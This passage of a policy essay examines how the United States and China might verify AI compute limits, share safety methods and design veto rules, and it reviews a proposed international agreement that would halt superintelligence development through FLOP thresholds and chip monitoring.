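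The safest tests to share are often the least reassuring. A shared test for biased answers, for example, would do little to calm a government worried about cyberattacks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. It found strong agreement on transparency to users and moderate or strong agreement on every other major risk it tracked except privacy. These subjects would be easy to start with. But the research ended before President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, one of its most important American sources, and agreement on which risks matter doesn't make the tests safe to exchange.

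Monitoring compute could give earlier warning of a dangerous project. Governments could count some large data centres from outside, but learning what the chips are doing requires access to the data centre or to equipment attached to it. An inspector with that access might also see the security system, or discover where an attack on the power supply would do the most damage. If Washington and Beijing were deterring each other by threatening to sabotage data centres, they would have a particular reason to collect this information.

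Remote checks could reveal less. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the computation. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of restraint with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could photograph each other's territory from the air only with approved sensors of limited resolution. They also warn that a rival that helped develop a verification system might hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to cheat. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults would reduce that risk. These measures would not make military uses of AI easier to separate from civilian ones, a difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines.

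American data centres should be easier to open to inspectors than a weapons factory because private companies own most of them. Belfield's partnership could make inspection harder. It would concentrate the most advanced training at a few sites protected by the American national security agencies, so inspectors there would come much closer to other secrets. Belfield hopes the partnership would also become the main site for arms-control inspections. That would probably depend on remote checks that do not yet work reliably enough.

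Joint development would leak the most, since engineers would need to share training methods and code. It would reassure each government about the joint project but not about a secret one elsewhere, so the members would also have to monitor compute. Bucknall and colleagues note that shared computers would make it easier to notice a partner using them to gain a decisive advantage, but would also give a partner more ways to misuse or sabotage the equipment. If both countries received the finished model, neither would have it first. That might ease China's fear of an American lead, but the United States would be giving up a lead that many American officials consider essential to their own security.

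### When does a rival share a safety technology?

States have sometimes shared safety technology with an enemy without giving away much else. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), give two reasons this was possible. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental nuclear war, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

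AI developers could also ask whether each safety method can be shared without revealing how their models are built. Rivals can easily share a definition of an incident, because neither side has to describe its models. A method for controlling a model might not be safe to share if it works only when the developer also reveals how it trained the model. Later nuclear locks were harder to separate from the design of the warhead than earlier ones, so early success in sharing AI safety methods would not mean that later methods were equally harmless to share.

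Experts who already know each other may find it easier to decide what they can safely share. RAND says earlier contact helped cooperation with the Soviet Union on these locks, while the lack of it impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. It therefore favours limited contact on AI now, even if governments aren't ready for a technical exchange. Such contact can continue after official relations worsen. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. Rivalry has since stopped official joint work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

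Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from political events, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible between adversaries. Governments that previously relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. If so, it may help to have a monitoring method ready before relations improve.

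### Can members keep a rival from blocking decisions?

A veto does less harm when members remain free to act outside the institution. After Russia obstructed the Wassenaar lists, the United States and several allies introduced matching export controls on some advanced technologies through their own laws. Similarly, China could delay a shared definition of an AI incident, but that would not stop the United States from imposing reporting rules on American companies.

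A veto is more dangerous when an agreement limits what members may do. Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two thirds each year. After two years, a run at one ninth of the limit would achieve what once took a run at the full limit. If changing the limit requires unanimity, either country could make the ban nearly useless by refusing to lower it.

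The two states could instead agree at the start that the limit will fall by two thirds every year unless both vote to stop it. A member that blocked new decisions would then leave the stricter rule in place. This would work only if staying remained better than leaving, because a government that disliked the rule could still withdraw.

If no country has a veto, a rival that others can outvote may fear that they will use the institution against it, as Moscow feared when it rejected the Baruch Plan. In line with the binding model, members could decide ordinary reporting procedures by majority vote, while each country kept a veto over decisions that would make it significantly weaker. Members would have to agree on which decisions allow a veto before they knew whom a particular decision would hurt.

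### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a deep institution built around the United States and China. The two rivals would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement, and could later add other states with significant power over AI development. The wider coalition would try to include every country by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. If one began to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or try to disrupt the work.

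The agreement would measure training runs in FLOP, the number of basic calculations they use. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously would need several years to reach 10²⁴.

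Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Governments would also search for hidden chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this should catch a lot of cheating but would also expose many secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider the danger of superintelligence worse.

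Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training. The compute needed for a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that takes 16 chips today would take fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues reject as morally undesirable. Research is harder to observe than a data centre, so they propose interviewing the relevant scientists, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. Those interviews could reveal much more than whether someone had broken the rules.

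The proposal meets one condition for binding quite well, because the council would have two members with equal power and neither could outvote the other, even if its economy grew. A halt would also slow the shift in power that makes future promises hard to believe. In return, the United States would have to give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks.

The deterrents to leaving are much less convincing. Sanctions and threats of disruption might restrain a small country, but using them against the United States or China could start the war that the agreement was meant to avoid. The Baruch Plan had the same weakness. Because members would keep their chips, the United States or China could also leave and resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a defector to spend a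 decade or more rebuilding. They choose the milder version partly because governments are more likely to accept it.

Leaving would also be easier for the country with more compute. The United States has roughly seven times as much as China, so if training time depended only on the number of chips, a project that took the United States two months would take China about fourteen. China would therefore have more to fear if the agreement collapsed suddenly. Members could reduce the gap by placing some chips under joint control or requiring both governments to approve their use, but that would bring the agreement closer to pooled control and make it harder for Washington to accept.

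Fear of superintelligence could deter both countries from leaving, as in the trust dilemma. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stricter limits as concern grows. The early stages could work because neither government would yet be giving up much by staying.

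The agreement is meant to last until the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have shown over years that they can keep advanced AI aligned with human interests. But such a record would weaken the fear that had kept members from leaving. Their other possible conditions include a globally monitored development project, so ending the halt safely might require the joint work with China that Belfield rules out.
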